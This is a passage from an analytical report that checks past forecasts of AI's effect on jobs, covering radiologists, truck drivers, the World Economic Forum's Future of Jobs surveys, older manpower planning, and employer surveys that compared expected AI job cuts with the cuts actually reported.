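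With AI: 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) ≈ 80.5 percent

Without AI: 5.0 / (5.0 + 1.76) ≈ 74 percent

Most of the improvement therefore came from finding more cancers at screening. Interval cancers fell by 12 percent, which could be due to chance, but the trial showed that AI was not substantially worse on this measure. Screening can also find cancers that would never have harmed the patient. The European panel thinks this explains little of the gain, because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes. Screening correctly cleared 98.5 percent of healthy women in both groups.

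Interim results showed a 44 percent cut in radiologists' reading workload. If standard screening takes two readings per woman, that leaves an average of 1.12 readings, so a single radiologist read about 88 percent of the AI group's mammograms. The saving could not exceed 50 percent under this design, because a person still read every image. American radiologists usually read mammograms alone, so the same system would save them much less.

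The trial therefore shows that one radiologist with AI can do better than two without it. It does not show that AI alone does better than radiologists, which is what Hinton predicted. By 2021, AI alone already did better on some narrow tasks, but the forecast had not come true across the full range of scans, and the evidence up to 2026 supports it only in part. The software is still improving. *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Wu, 2026) describes systems that can draft preliminary interpretations and suggest diagnoses, which is much closer to the whole task of reading a scan than giving a yes-or-no answer about pneumonia.

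### Why hospitals still needed radiologists

Reading images is only part of a radiologist's job. A 2012 study of three hospitals found that radiologists spent 36 percent of their time on it and the rest supervising scans, advising other doctors, teaching and checking which scans patients needed. The proportion varies widely between radiology jobs. Jeff Chang, a former emergency radiologist who co-founded the company Rad AI, used to read 150 to 200 studies in a night shift, which leaves little time for anything else.

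Suppose the number of scans grows by 25 percent, as caseloads did, and radiologists' other work grows with it. The table shows how many radiologists would then be needed for every 100 at the start.

| Reading time saved by AI | Reading takes 36 percent of the job | Reading takes 90 percent of the job |
|---|---|---|
| None | 125 | 125 |
| A quarter | 114 | 97 |
| Half | 103 | 69 |
| All | 80 | 13 |

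AI could halve the time hospital radiologists spend reading scans without reducing their employment. But if it did all the reading, one in five of them would become unnecessary even with the growth in scans, and the share would be far higher among radiologists who mostly read scans. Radiologists' other tasks alone therefore cannot explain why employment grew.

The savings so far have been much smaller than those in the lower rows. Rad AI says that its software, which writes the conclusions of reports, saves a radiologist close to an hour per shift. According to The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025), a Mayo Clinic radiologist saves 15 to 30 minutes on each kidney image with a tool she helped develop. That saving is large but limited to one type of scan. By one 2024 estimate, only 48 percent of radiologists used AI at all.

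Regulation and payment rules prevent hospitals from going much further. Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading. US regulators will clear software to work without a doctor, but the developer has to show that the software rejects any image it cannot handle. One of the few such systems, which screens for diabetic eye disease, accepts only adults not already diagnosed with the disease and stops if the photographs are too poor.

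Hospitals also need someone to take legal responsibility for diagnoses. Diagnostic errors account for about a third of American malpractice payouts, and a faulty program could harm thousands of patients before anyone noticed. Many insurers therefore cover only readings that a physician has reviewed. A hospital that let software sign its reports might save on salaries but have to pay claims for missed cancers itself.

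Demand for scans kept rising as well. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists at one Vancouver hospital became 27 percent more productive with ordinary X-rays and 98 percent more productive with CT scans, and none lost their jobs. In the United States, imaging per insured patient rose by 60 percent between 2000 and 2008. Faster results made scans worth ordering in more cases, the effect of elastic demand described earlier. AI may now be increasing demand in the same way, but an ageing population and wider insurance coverage would have increased imaging anyway. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* notes that recent guidelines extend breast screening to younger and older women, which will use up some of the time AI saves.

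More scans also require more people to perform them. Jones (2026) writes in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* that the San Francisco Bay Area has about 2,920 radiologic technologists, who operate the machines, about 600 fewer than a labour market of its size would normally have. Jones runs workforce training at a large hospital system there, so he has a stake in the shortage, but the hiring data also suggest one, with about one hire for every four advertised jobs.

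Of these explanations, the requirement for a physician's final reading probably matters most for the long-run forecast. If software saves radiologists some time on each scan, growing demand can fill that time, but only if each extra scan still needs a radiologist. If Medicare started paying for readings by software alone and insurers covered them, jobs that consist almost entirely of reading scans would be at risk first.

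Hinton revised the forecast in May 2025. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expects AI and radiologists to interpret most images together, with AI making radiologists "a whole lot more efficient", as quoted by The Decoder. The correction is reasonable, but it does not justify his original advice to stop training radiologists, because a forecast about image analysis alone would have been a reason only to change how they train.

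Some current forecasts go just as far in the opposite direction. HealthDay's *Current Radiologist Shortage Projected to Persist to 2055* reports a projection of 26 to 40 percent more radiologists in 2055 than in 2023, depending on the number of training places. Thirty years is a long time to forecast for an occupation whose main task AI is already learning to do.

### Forecasts of self-driving vehicles, 2015 to 2019

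Truck drivers had less protection from automation than radiologists. Driving schools train them in three to six months, and driving takes up most of their workday. Federal rules allow up to 11 hours of driving in a 14-hour shift.

Those rules also give companies a reason to want driverless trucks. At an average of 60 miles per hour, a 1,000-mile trip takes 16.7 hours of driving. A person driving alone has to stop for 10 hours on the way, so the trip takes at least 26.7 hours. A driverless truck could finish it in about 17 hours, plus refuelling time, and start its next trip sooner.

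Many executives thought the technology was close.

| Date | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2015 | Chris Urmson, head of Google's self-driving car project | The team would try to ensure that Urmson's 11-year-old son did not need a driving licence in four and a half years | No driverless service was open to the general public by late 2019 |
| December 2015 | Elon Musk, chief executive of Tesla | Complete autonomy in about two years | Teslas still needed constant supervision at the end of 2017 |
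| September 2016 | John Zimmer, president of the ride-hailing company Lyft | Self-driving cars would provide most Lyft rides within five years | People drove almost all Lyft rides in 2021 |
| May 2017 | International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body | Driverless trucks could make up to 4.4 million of 6.4 million driving jobs in the US and Europe unnecessary by 2030 | Open |
| April 2019 | Elon Musk | More than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Tesla had none in 2020 |

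Musk also said in October 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. The company did not make the trip. At the end of 2025, a Tesla owner reported crossing the country without having to take over, but was in the driver's seat and ready to do so.

Musk reached the figure of a million robotaxis by counting cars that customers would already own. He argued that these cars had the necessary cameras and computers, so a software update could turn them into taxis almost overnight. The forecast was unusual because adoption would have followed capability with hardly any delay. But the plan depended on the software, which was not ready.

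Demonstrations made self-driving look closer than it was. Suppose a system needs human help once every 1,000 miles. It would probably complete a 100-mile demonstration without help, but a truck that covers 100,000 miles a year would need help about 100 times. A company can remove the driver only when the vehicle can deal safely with rare events, such as a person lying in the road. In San Francisco in October 2023, a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following year.

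### Driverless taxis and trucks in service

Driverless vehicles are now in regular commercial use, but on a much smaller scale than the executives predicted. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020. By the end of 2025 it had about 2,500 cars and was giving several hundred thousand paid rides a week in five metropolitan areas. It expanded to more cities in 2026. Baidu and other Chinese companies run similar services. Tesla began offering rides in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat, and started removing the employee from some cars in January 2026.

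Driverless freight arrived later. Aurora, which Urmson co-founded after leaving Google, began hauling goods between Dallas and Houston without a driver in spring 2025. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer, though the software still did the driving. Kodiak runs driverless trucks that carry sand to oil and gas sites in Texas. Aurora planned to have hundreds of driverless trucks by the end of 2026. Even 500 trucks, each doing the work of three drivers, would replace 1,500 people, or fewer than one in a thousand American truck drivers.

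Urmson's forecast was too early. Waymo's public service opened about a year after the deadline, although teenagers in most of the country still need a licence to get around by car. Musk's forecast of complete autonomy was also too early, by at least eight years in Tesla's case. The forecast of a million robotaxis was wrong, since even Waymo's fleet at the end of 2025 was about one four-hundredth of that size. Zimmer was wrong about both how soon the cars would work and how quickly Lyft could put them into service.

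### The number of truck drivers

Employment moved in the opposite direction from the warnings. The table shows BLS figures for drivers of heavy and tractor-trailer trucks.

| Year | Projected ten years earlier | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | – | 1,798,400 |
| 2018 | 2,031,300 | 1,958,800 |
| 2019 | – | 2,029,900 |
| 2024 | – | 2,235,100 |
| 2029 | 2,060,500 | Open |
| 2034 | 2,324,400 | Open |

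The number of truck drivers grew by 10 percent between 2019 and 2024, but hardly any trucks drove themselves in those years, so automation had no chance to reduce employment. The growth therefore doesn't show what will happen once driverless trucks are common. Truck drivers kept their jobs mainly because driverless trucks took longer to develop than predicted, unlike radiologists, who kept theirs even though AI became good at some of their work.

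The Bureau of Labor Statistics was somewhat too cautious about truck driver employment. Fisher (2020) reports in *Employment growth in trucking expected to slow down* that the agency cut its ten-year growth forecast for truck drivers from 5 percent to 2 percent between its 2019 and 2020 editions. By 2024 there were about 175,000 more drivers than it had projected for 2029. The agency's *Heavy and Tractor-trailer Truck Drivers* projects a further 4 percent increase by 2034.

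That projection is weak evidence against rapid automation, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) assumes normal technical progress. Its *Employment Projections* (2026) warns that the agency's methods would be unlikely to give reasonable results if technology advanced much faster than in the past.

The International Transport Forum's estimate can't be fully checked until 2030, but its fastest scenario now looks very unlikely. For 4.4 million jobs to disappear by then, about a million would have to go each year, and there are still almost no driverless trucks. Estimates of this kind also depend on which drivers they include. Some American forecasts used a broad category of about three million workers that includes people who deliver parcels or sell goods from a van. In 2018 the sociologist Steve Viscelli estimated that only 294,000 long-distance drivers were among those most at risk.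 Motorway driving between depots is the easiest part of the job to automate, and companies may still want people to drive on city streets and to load and secure cargo.

If driverless trucks spread, the first job losses may be hard to see. BLS expects about 237,600 openings for truck drivers each year, and all but about 9,000 of them come from people leaving the occupation. Trucking companies could therefore leave half of those vacancies unfilled and shrink their workforce by 5 percent a year without dismissing anyone.

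## The World Economic Forum's surveys of employers on jobs and skills

The World Economic Forum, which hosts the annual meeting of business and political leaders in Davos, asks large employers how they expect jobs and skills to change over about five years. It has published the answers in six Future of Jobs reports since 2016. The reports are based on the expectations of the people who hire, whereas exposure scores are based on what machines can do and Bureau of Labor Statistics projections largely on past trends. Newspapers often quote the Forum's totals as forecasts of how many jobs the world will gain or lose.

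### From a questionnaire to a global total

The respondents are chief executives and heads of personnel, training and strategy. According to the World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2025* (2025), partner organisations send the survey to leading companies, with a threshold of 500 employees. That edition used 1,043 responses from companies with 14.1 million workers. The first edition covered 371 companies with 13 million workers, and the 2020 edition covered nearly 300 with 8 million. More than 1,500 employers with over 24 million workers responded for the newest edition, the World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2027* (2026). None of these samples is random, so even the largest may not represent employers in general. The survey excludes small firms and informal work.

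Each respondent names up to five occupations in each of four groups: large ones they expect to grow, large ones they expect to shrink, large ones they expect to stay stable, and small but important ones they expect to grow. They then estimate what share of the company's workforce is in each group and how much the growing and shrinking groups will change. The Forum averages the answers for each occupation, counting "stable" as zero change, and multiplies the average by the number of people who do that job worldwide.

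Suppose 100 companies, each with the same share of its staff working as bank tellers, answer about that occupation. Sixty expect to employ 20 percent fewer tellers, thirty expect no change and ten expect 10 percent more. In a simplified version of the Forum's calculation, the average is

(60 × −20 + 30 × 0 + 10 × 10) / 100 = −11 percent

If the world has 5 million tellers, the estimate is a loss of 550,000 jobs.

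The worldwide numbers come from the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency. Its data on occupations don't include China, so the Forum assumed that Chinese workers are spread across occupations like workers elsewhere. The 2025 totals cover 1.18 billion employees, about 84 for each worker at a surveyed company. The Forum left out another 1.58 billion because too few employers had answered about their occupations. The agency's counts include people at small firms, so the method applies large companies' expectations to them too.

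An earlier edition, *Future of Jobs 2018*, used a cruder method. The surveyed companies expected to gain 1.74 million jobs and lose 0.98 million. The Forum extrapolated to large firms worldwide by multiplying both numbers by about 76, which produced the well-known figures of 133 million jobs created and 75 million displaced. It described these figures as one set in a range of estimates, but many news reports left that out.

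### Six editions compared

| Edition | Period | Jobs created | Jobs lost | Core skills expected to change | Tasks done by machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2015–20 | 2 million | 7.1 million | 35 percent | No forecast |
| 2018 | 2018–22 | 133 million | 75 million | 42 percent | 29 percent, rising to 42 by 2022 and 52 by 2025 |
| 2020 | 2020–25 | 97 million | 85 million | 40 percent | 33 percent, rising to 47 by 2025 |
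| 2023 | 2023–27 | 69 million | 83 million | 44 percent | 34 percent, rising to 42 by 2027 |
| 2025 | 2025–30 | 170 million | 92 million | 39 percent | 22 percent mainly by technology, rising to 34 by 2030 |
| 2027 | 2027–32 | 217 million | 128 million | 40 percent | AI in use in 79 percent of roles by 2032 (a different measure) |

Expected job losses rose tenfold in the two years between the first two editions because the Forum changed how it calculated the totals and which workers they covered. The 2016 figures were for 15 economies, which had about 65 percent of the world's workforce, according to Dawn's *Robots to make 5m jobless by 2020* (2016).

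The editions are easier to compare in percentages. Workplace Insight's *Around a quarter of jobs will shift over the next five years* notes that the 2023 totals covered 673 million jobs, so employers expected to create jobs equal to about 10 percent of that number and eliminate 12 percent. In the 2025 edition, they expected to create 14 percent and eliminate 8 percent. The expected net gain rose from 78 million jobs in the 2025 edition to 89 million in the 2027 edition, but fell from 7 to 6 percent of employment.

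The totals also cover different causes. In 2018 and 2020 the Forum estimated the effects of a new division of labour between people and machines. Later editions add population growth, trade, energy policy and the state of the economy. Gibson (2026) reports in *One in seven will be left behind despite 89m net new jobs* that employers in the newest edition expect AI to create about 19 million jobs and displace 18 million. Most of the 128 million job losses they expect by 2032 therefore have other causes, and it is a mistake to quote that figure as a forecast of losses to AI.

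### Why nobody can score the job totals

The forecast periods of the first three editions have ended, but their job totals can't be scored properly. Official statistics count how many people work as bank tellers, but not how many tellers lost their jobs because of a new division of labour between people and machines. Total employment is a poor substitute because it also changes for unrelated reasons. The pandemic eliminated far more jobs in 2020 than the 7.1 million in the first edition. In an ordinary year, population growth adds tens of millions of workers, so higher world employment in 2022 would not confirm that machines had created 58 million more jobs than they displaced. Surveys that ask only about the respondent's own company avoid this problem, because a researcher can look up how many people the company later employed.

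Even the direction of the net figure is uncertain. The World Economic Forum's *Forecasts for labour market evolution in 2020-2025* describes a 2020 survey in which companies expected declining occupations to shrink from 15.4 to 9 percent of their workforce and emerging ones to grow from 7.8 to 13.5 percent. That is a loss of 6.4 percentage points and a gain of 5.7, yet the Forum estimated that 12 million more jobs would be created than displaced worldwide. Giving some countries and industries more weight could explain the difference. If so, the net gain depended as much on how the Forum scaled up employers' answers as on the answers themselves.

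The lists of growing and declining occupations are easier to check, at least for the United States. The 2018 edition listed software developers as growing, which was right there up to 2022. It also listed accountants and auditors as declining, but their number in the United States grew by about a tenth between 2018 and 2024. Employers were right that the number of data entry clerks would fall, but that occupation had been shrinking for decades, so extending the trend would have produced the same forecast.

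### Employers expected machines to take over tasks faster than they did

The share of tasks done by machines is the best test of employers' predictions in these reports, because the Forum has repeatedly asked employers for both the current share and the share they expect by a given year. In 2018, employers put it at 29 percent of working hours and expected 42 percent by 2022. The Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2023* puts the 2022 share at 34 percent, a rise of 5 points instead of the expected 13.

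The 2020 forecast did worse. Employers put the share at 33 percent that year and expected it to reach 47 percent by 2025. Steady progress would have brought it to about 41 percent by 2023, but it had risen by only one point. A forecast of no change would have been closer both times. It would have missed by 5 points the first time, when employers missed by 8, and by 1 point the second time, when the path employers expected was about 7 points too high. Employers then lowered their forecast to 42 percent by 2027, the level they had previously expected for 2022.

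The Forum had changed the question by the 2025 edition. Employers now divided tasks into those done mainly by people (47 percent), mainly by technology (22 percent) and by both together (30 percent). If the shared work is split equally, machines do 37 percent of the total, well below the 47 percent forecast for 2025. Counting all of it as machine work gives 52 percent, the same figure employers had predicted for 2025 in the 2018 edition. The share reaches 47 percent only if five-sixths of the shared work is counted as machine work. The forecast was probably too high again, but the new categories make it impossible to be sure.

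These "actual" shares are themselves employers' impressions, not measured hours, and they come from a different group of companies each time. The 2023 answers date from the first months after ChatGPT's release, and the 2025 answers from mid-2024. The pattern is still informative because employers overestimated how quickly machines would take over work in their companies, whereas specialists underestimated how quickly AI models would improve on standard tests.

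### Forecasts of skills

In every edition, employers have expected between 35 and 44 percent of workers' core skills to change within about five years. The figure changed little through the pandemic and the arrival of generative AI, so it may reflect a general feeling that work is changing fast more than knowledge of particular jobs.

No edition reports how many skills actually changed, but job advertisements allow a rough check. In 2016 American employers expected 29 percent of the most important skills to change by 2020, according to IT-Online. *Shifting Skills, Moving Targets, and Remaking the Workforce* (2022), by the Burning Glass Institute and partners, compared the 20 skills that American employers requested most for each job in 2016 and 2021. For the average job, 37 percent had changed. The two measures differ, and the second covers the pandemic, but employers seem to have predicted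 roughly the right amount of change and may have underestimated it.

Predicting which skills will matter is more useful to a student than predicting how many will change.

| Edition | Skills that employers ranked as rising or most important for the years ahead |
|---|---|
| 2016 | Complex problem-solving, critical thinking, creativity |
| 2018 | Analytical thinking, active learning, creativity, technology design and programming |
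| 2020 | Analytical thinking, active learning, complex problem-solving |
| 2023 | Creative thinking, analytical thinking, technology literacy |
| 2025 | AI and big data, networks and cybersecurity, technology literacy |
| 2027 | AI literacy and other technology skills, with human skills close behind |

Most of the early entries are so general that they could hardly turn out wrong, since few managers would say they need less critical thinking. They also have some outside support. Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate in McKinsey's *Workforce in motion* that American demand for adaptability has grown fivefold since 2022, and that demand for resilience, curiosity and willingness to learn has tripled. But demand for AI fluency grew elevenfold over the same period. None of the top ten skills in the 2020 edition, published two years before ChatGPT, mentioned AI, so employers did not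 foresee the skill they now put first.

### Coding

During the 2010s, politicians and technology executives often advised young people to learn to code, but employers in the 2016 edition expected social skills to be in greater demand than narrow technical skills such as programming. By 2018 employers listed programming among the rising skills. WORKTECH Academy's *Jobs market set for major disruption says World Economic Forum* covers the 2025 edition, in which software developers were still among the fastest-growing occupations.

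The forecast of growing demand was correct for years and then became much less reliable. American advertisements for software developers on the job site Indeed more than doubled between February 2020 and early 2022, but by early 2025 they were about a third below their February 2020 level. In the first version of the Stanford payroll study, employment of developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20 percent from its peak in late 2022. Someone who started a computing degree in 2019 because of the forecast would have graduated into a far weaker market than expected, whether the main cause was AI, interest rates or the end of the pandemic hiring boom.

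Employers now disagree about the future of programming. In the 2027 edition, 24 percent expect the use of programming skills to fall by 2032. Employers also expect 22 percent fewer web developers and 16 percent fewer software testers, but fast growth for full-stack engineers, who build both the visible part of an application and the systems behind it. Similarly, the number of computer programmers fell in the past while the number of applications software engineers rose. AI can increase demand for software while reducing demand for people who write code by hand, so a forecast that combines the two as "demand for coding" gives a student little guidance.

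### Prompt engineering

The Forum called prompt engineering, the work of writing and testing instructions for an AI model, the top "job of the future", according to Oguz Acar's article *AI Prompt Engineering Isn't the Future* (2023) in Harvard Business Review. In 2023 Anthropic advertised a prompt engineering job with a salary of up to $335,000, and Robin Li, chief executive of the Chinese technology company Baidu, predicted that half of the world's jobs would be in prompt engineering within ten years.

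Acar disagreed, arguing that newer models would understand ordinary requests better and that the lasting skill would be defining a problem well. The evidence since then favours Acar. On Indeed, searches for prompt engineer jobs rose from 2 per million in January 2023 to 144 per million that April, then settled at 20 to 30. When Microsoft surveyed 31,000 workers in 2025, prompt engineer ranked second to last among the new AI-related roles that companies were considering.

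Some people have the title, but it has not become a common occupation. Models became easier to instruct, and companies taught their existing staff to use them. The forecast was right that many people would need to know how to work with AI, and 82 percent of employers in the 2027 edition expect the use of AI literacy to increase. The mistake was to assume that a new task would become a separate job. Li's ten-year prediction can't be settled until 2033. It could seem to come true if someone counted every worker who types requests into an AI system, but a person choosing a career in 2023 would hardly have understood it that way.

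### Governments' older attempts to plan for skills

Governments tried to forecast the need for skills long before the Forum did. From the 1950s to the 1970s, many used "manpower planning" to decide how many engineers, doctors or teachers to train. The planners forecast an industry's output, divided it by expected output per worker to get employment, and multiplied the result by the share of workers who would need a given qualification. They compared the number of qualified workers needed with the existing supply.

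Suppose an industry has 100,000 workers, 5 percent of them engineers, and the government expects output to grow by half in ten years. If output per worker stays the same, the industry will need 150,000 workers, including 7,500 engineers, 2,500 more than before. If output per worker grows by 3 percent a year, it will be 34 percent higher after ten years, and the industry will need about 111,600 workers, including 5,580 engineers, 580 more than before. An error of three percentage points in one assumption would lead the government to plan for more than four times as many additional engineers as the industry needs.

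In the early 1960s the OECD used this approach in the Mediterranean Regional Project to estimate how many educated workers Greece, Italy, Portugal, Spain, Turkey and Yugoslavia would need by 1975. Robinson Hollister's 1967 evaluation for the OECD showed that the estimates were very sensitive to assumptions about productivity and each industry's mix of occupations. *The Practice of Manpower Forecasting* (1973), by Bashir Ahamad and Mark Blaug, compared forecasts from several countries with what happened and found large errors, many of which came from wrong assumptions about productivity. The method also treated the number of engineers per worker as a technical requirement, although employers can hire technicians instead when engineers are scarce or expensive.

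British planners seriously misjudged the need even for doctors, whose training and hiring the government largely controlled. In 1957 a committee under Henry Willink predicted a surplus and recommended admitting about a tenth fewer medical students. The population then grew faster than the committee had assumed, and more doctors emigrated. Within a few years hospitals were short of staff and relied heavily on doctors from abroad. In 1968 a royal commission called for a large increase in training places. Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists also risked causing a shortage.

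By 1991 the World Bank economist George Psacharopoulos was recommending that governments replace manpower forecasts with labour market analysis, which uses evidence such as wages and unemployment by type of education. These figures describe the present, so they can also mislead someone whose training will take many years. But a government can check them every year and adjust, instead of committing to one forecast of the economy a decade ahead.

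### The Forum's case for its reports

The Forum presents the reports as a guide to planning. According to the World Economic Forum's *Five Million Jobs by 2020* (2016), the first edition was meant to help businesses and governments prepare workers for technological change. A stated core principle of the Forum's *Future of Jobs Report* is that leaders' decisions today will determine how work turns out. On this view, a wrong jobs total is not necessarily a failure, since the warning may have prompted retraining in time.

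This defence is fair for much of the surveys' content. Employers know something about their own plans, and a training college can use that information without believing a global total. Tilo (2026) reports in *1 in 7 workers at risk despite 89m net jobs gain* that 59 percent of employers in the newest edition plan to redesign jobs and half plan to move staff from declining jobs to growing ones. They also expect 14 in every 100 workers to need training they are unlikely to get, up from 11 two years earlier.

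The planning defence is weaker for the headline numbers, because the Forum has often announced them as predictions. In 2018 it titled a press release *Machines Will Do More Tasks Than Humans by 2025* and predicted 58 million net new jobs. A paper the Forum published in January 2026 fits the defence better. UK Malayalee's *Global economy faces uncertainty in 2026 as AI reshapes jobs worldwide* (2026) describes the paper's four scenarios for 2030, which vary with how fast AI advances and how well prepared workers are. A company can test a hiring plan against all four without relying on any one of them. The Forum could also make its surveys more useful to planners by asking the same companies two years later whether they had redesigned jobs and retrained workers as they intended.

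## Executives' forecasts for their own companies, compared with what happened

The most direct way to test executives' forecasts is to ask what they expect at their own company, then ask what happened once the forecast period is over. McKinsey, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and the data company S&P Global have all done this for AI's effect on jobs since 2024. In the McKinsey and New York Fed surveys, many more companies expected AI to cut jobs than later reported cuts. In the S&P Global survey, more companies expected AI to add jobs than to cut them, but a year later more reported cuts than gains. These outcomes are respondents' own judgements of AI's effect, since payroll records show how many people a company employs but not why.

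### Job cuts expected in 2025 and reported in 2026

In June and July 2025, McKinsey asked 1,753 people at organisations that used AI how they expected AI to change their organisation's number of employees over the next year. In May and June 2026, it asked 1,521 people how AI had changed that number over the past year. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) compares the answers.

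| Effect of AI on the organisation's employment | Expected in 2025 | Reported in 2026 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decrease | 32 percent | 14 percent | 39 percent |
| Little or no change | 43 percent | 66 percent | 43 percent |
| Increase | 13 percent | 8 percent | 10 percent |

The remaining respondents did not know. McKinsey counted any change of less than 3 percent as little or no change.

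Fewer than half as many respondents reported a decrease in employment as had expected one. More respondents had also expected an increase than reported one, so pessimism alone doesn't explain the error. Altogether, 45 percent had expected AI to change employment noticeably in either direction, and only 22 percent said it had.

Among the 2026 respondents who used AI in their own work, about 44 percent were top executives, 28 percent were other senior managers, and the rest were middle managers and staff. Most people in the second survey had not taken part in the first, but Tinkoff and colleagues found the same pattern among the 552 who answered both. A change in the sample is therefore unlikely to explain the gap.

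Predicting no cuts at any organisation would have been more accurate. That prediction would have missed the reported share by 14 percentage points, whereas respondents missed it by 18. It would also have been wrong about fewer individual organisations, even on the assumption most favourable to respondents, that every organisation that made cuts had expected to. If 32 of 100 organisations expected cuts and 14 of those made them, the respondents' forecasts would have been wrong about 18 organisations, compared with 14 for the prediction of no cuts.

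The baseline never predicts cuts, so workers can't use it to prepare for them. In the same favourable case, 44 percent of the employers that expected cuts would have made them (14 out of 32) and no others would have, so the forecasts would have been very useful to workers. If employers that expected cuts were instead no more likely to make them than the rest, the forecasts would have been useless to workers. McKinsey could find out which case is closer to the truth by checking whether the people who expected cuts in 2025 were the ones who reported them in 2026.

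Respondents have since raised their forecast, and 39 percent now expect AI to reduce employment at their organisation by mid-2027. If the same fraction of expected cuts happened as last time, about 17 percent would report a cut. That estimate is weak because it relies on a single year's results and companies now use AI differently. Among organisations with at least $1 billion in revenue, 40 percent are deploying AI agents at scale, up from 27 percent a year earlier.

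### Layoffs, hiring and retraining around New York

Every August since 2024, the New York Fed has asked businesses in New York and northern New Jersey whether they had used AI in the past six months and how they had adjusted their workforce because of it. In 2024 and 2025 it also asked what they expected over the next six months. The bank's economists published the results on its blog, Liberty Street Economics, in *AI and the Labor Market* (2024), *Are Businesses Scaling Back Hiring Due to AI?* (2025) and *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026). The table shows service firms' answers.

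| Action | Forecast made in August | Expected for the next six months | Reported at the time for the past six months | Reported a year later for the past six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI | 2024 | 32 percent | 25 percent | 40 percent |
| Use AI | 2025 | 44 percent | 40 percent | 61 percent |
| Lay off workers | 2024 | 12 percent | 10 percent | 1 percent |
| Lay off workers | 2025 | 13 percent | 1 percent | 4 percent |
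| Hire fewer workers | 2025 | Nearly a quarter | 12 percent | 15 percent |
| Hire more workers | 2024 | 19 percent | 5 percent | 11 percent |
| Hire more workers | 2025 | 10 to 15 percent | 11 percent | 13 percent |
| Retrain workers | 2024 | 53 percent | 24 percent | Just over a third |
| Retrain workers | 2025 | Nearly half | Just over a third | Just over a third |

The forecasts of layoffs were too high both times, but the reports they are compared with cover different months. The August 2025 forecast covered the six months to about February 2026, and the August 2026 report covered the six months after that. If a firm correctly forecast layoffs and made them in December, neither survey would have recorded them. Averaging the reports from before and after the missing months gives a rough estimate of 5.5 percent for the first forecast period and 2.5 percent for the second.

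The firms' forecasts were 6.5 and 10.5 points above these midpoints. A baseline forecast of no layoffs would have been 5.5 and 2.5 points too low, making it slightly more accurate the first time and much more accurate the second. But few people would have chosen that baseline in August 2024, because 10 percent of the service firms using AI had just reported layoffs.

The percentages also refer to different groups. Except in the rows on AI use, the forecasts cover firms that planned to use AI, and the reports cover firms that had used it. As a share of all service firms, the 2025 forecast of layoffs was 5.7 percent (13 percent of the 44 percent that planned to use AI), and the 2026 report was 2.4 percent (4 percent of the 61 percent that had used it). The forecast was therefore about twice the reported figure, rather than three times. The number of firms behind these figures may also be small.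 If 200 service firms had answered in August 2026, 122 of them would have been using AI, and 4 percent of those is about five firms.

Service firms underestimated in 2025 how many of them would use AI. That August, 44 percent expected to be using it within six months, and a year later 61 percent said they were. If adoption rose steadily over that year, about 50 percent were using AI at the six-month mark, which is still above the forecast. By the same measure, the 2024 forecast of 32 percent was almost exactly right. Since more firms adopted AI than expected, low adoption can't explain why so few laid people off. But at the typical service firm using AI in 2026, only 17 percent of workers used it.

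In each round, about half of the firms expected to retrain workers, but only about a third reported doing so a year later. This overestimate could matter more to workers than a false alarm about layoffs, because someone who waits for an employer's training programme may lose time they could have spent learning elsewhere. The firms' most accurate forecast was for extra hiring in the second round, when 10 to 15 percent expected it and 13 percent reported it.

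Manufacturers expected no AI layoffs in either year and reported none. They were right, though so was the baseline.

### Companies that expected AI to add jobs

Some companies have made the opposite mistake. In October 2024, S&P Global asked companies around the world how AI investment would affect their employment over the next 12 months. It reported a net balance, the percentage of companies expecting an increase minus the percentage expecting a decrease.

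The companies forecast a balance of +5. A year later, the balance for the past 12 months was −5, according to *The AI and labor landscape 2026* (De Lima, Johnston and Malin, 2026), so the forecast missed by 10 points. The companies had reported a balance of zero for the year before the forecast, so predicting either no effect or the same result as the previous year would have missed by 5 points.

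Large companies predicted the direction correctly, with a forecast of −4 and a result of −8. Small and medium-sized companies were more optimistic, with forecasts of +7 and +11.

A change in the sample may account for part of the error. S&P Global asked companies in mainland China about AI in 2025 but not in 2024, and more of them reported cutting staff than adding staff. A net balance also ignores the size of each change, so a company that cuts one job offsets a company that adds a thousand.

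Expressed as balances, the McKinsey forecast was −19 (13 minus 32) and the reported result was −6. The two surveys therefore had similar results for what AI had already done, but their forecasts differed by 24 points. They covered different companies, and McKinsey collected its forecasts about nine months later, when the mood may have changed.

S&P Global also asked 766 heads of department at American energy, retail and manufacturing companies in August and September 2024 how much their need for staff would change. The median forecast was a 7.5 percent fall within a year. Heads of IT departments expected a 9.8 percent fall in the staff needed for existing work. These forecasts are for the amount of labour the work requires, not for headcount. Over the next three years, 32 percent of the managers expected their department to stay the same size and 30 percent expected it to grow.

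Some of the savings were to come from hiring fewer people. The head of personnel at one energy company told S&P Global that the company would start by recruiting 30 people instead of 100 and would probably stop at 50. A survey that covers only layoffs would miss these cuts, which John Snyder called "silent firings".

Total headcount would be a poor way to score these forecasts. De Lima and colleagues count 994 companies in the S&P Global 1200, an index of very large companies, that had fewer employees in January 2026 than a year earlier, or 83 percent of the index. Most companies that had forecast an AI-related cut would therefore appear to have been right, whether or not AI caused the cut.

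### Forecasts of sales, prices and wages

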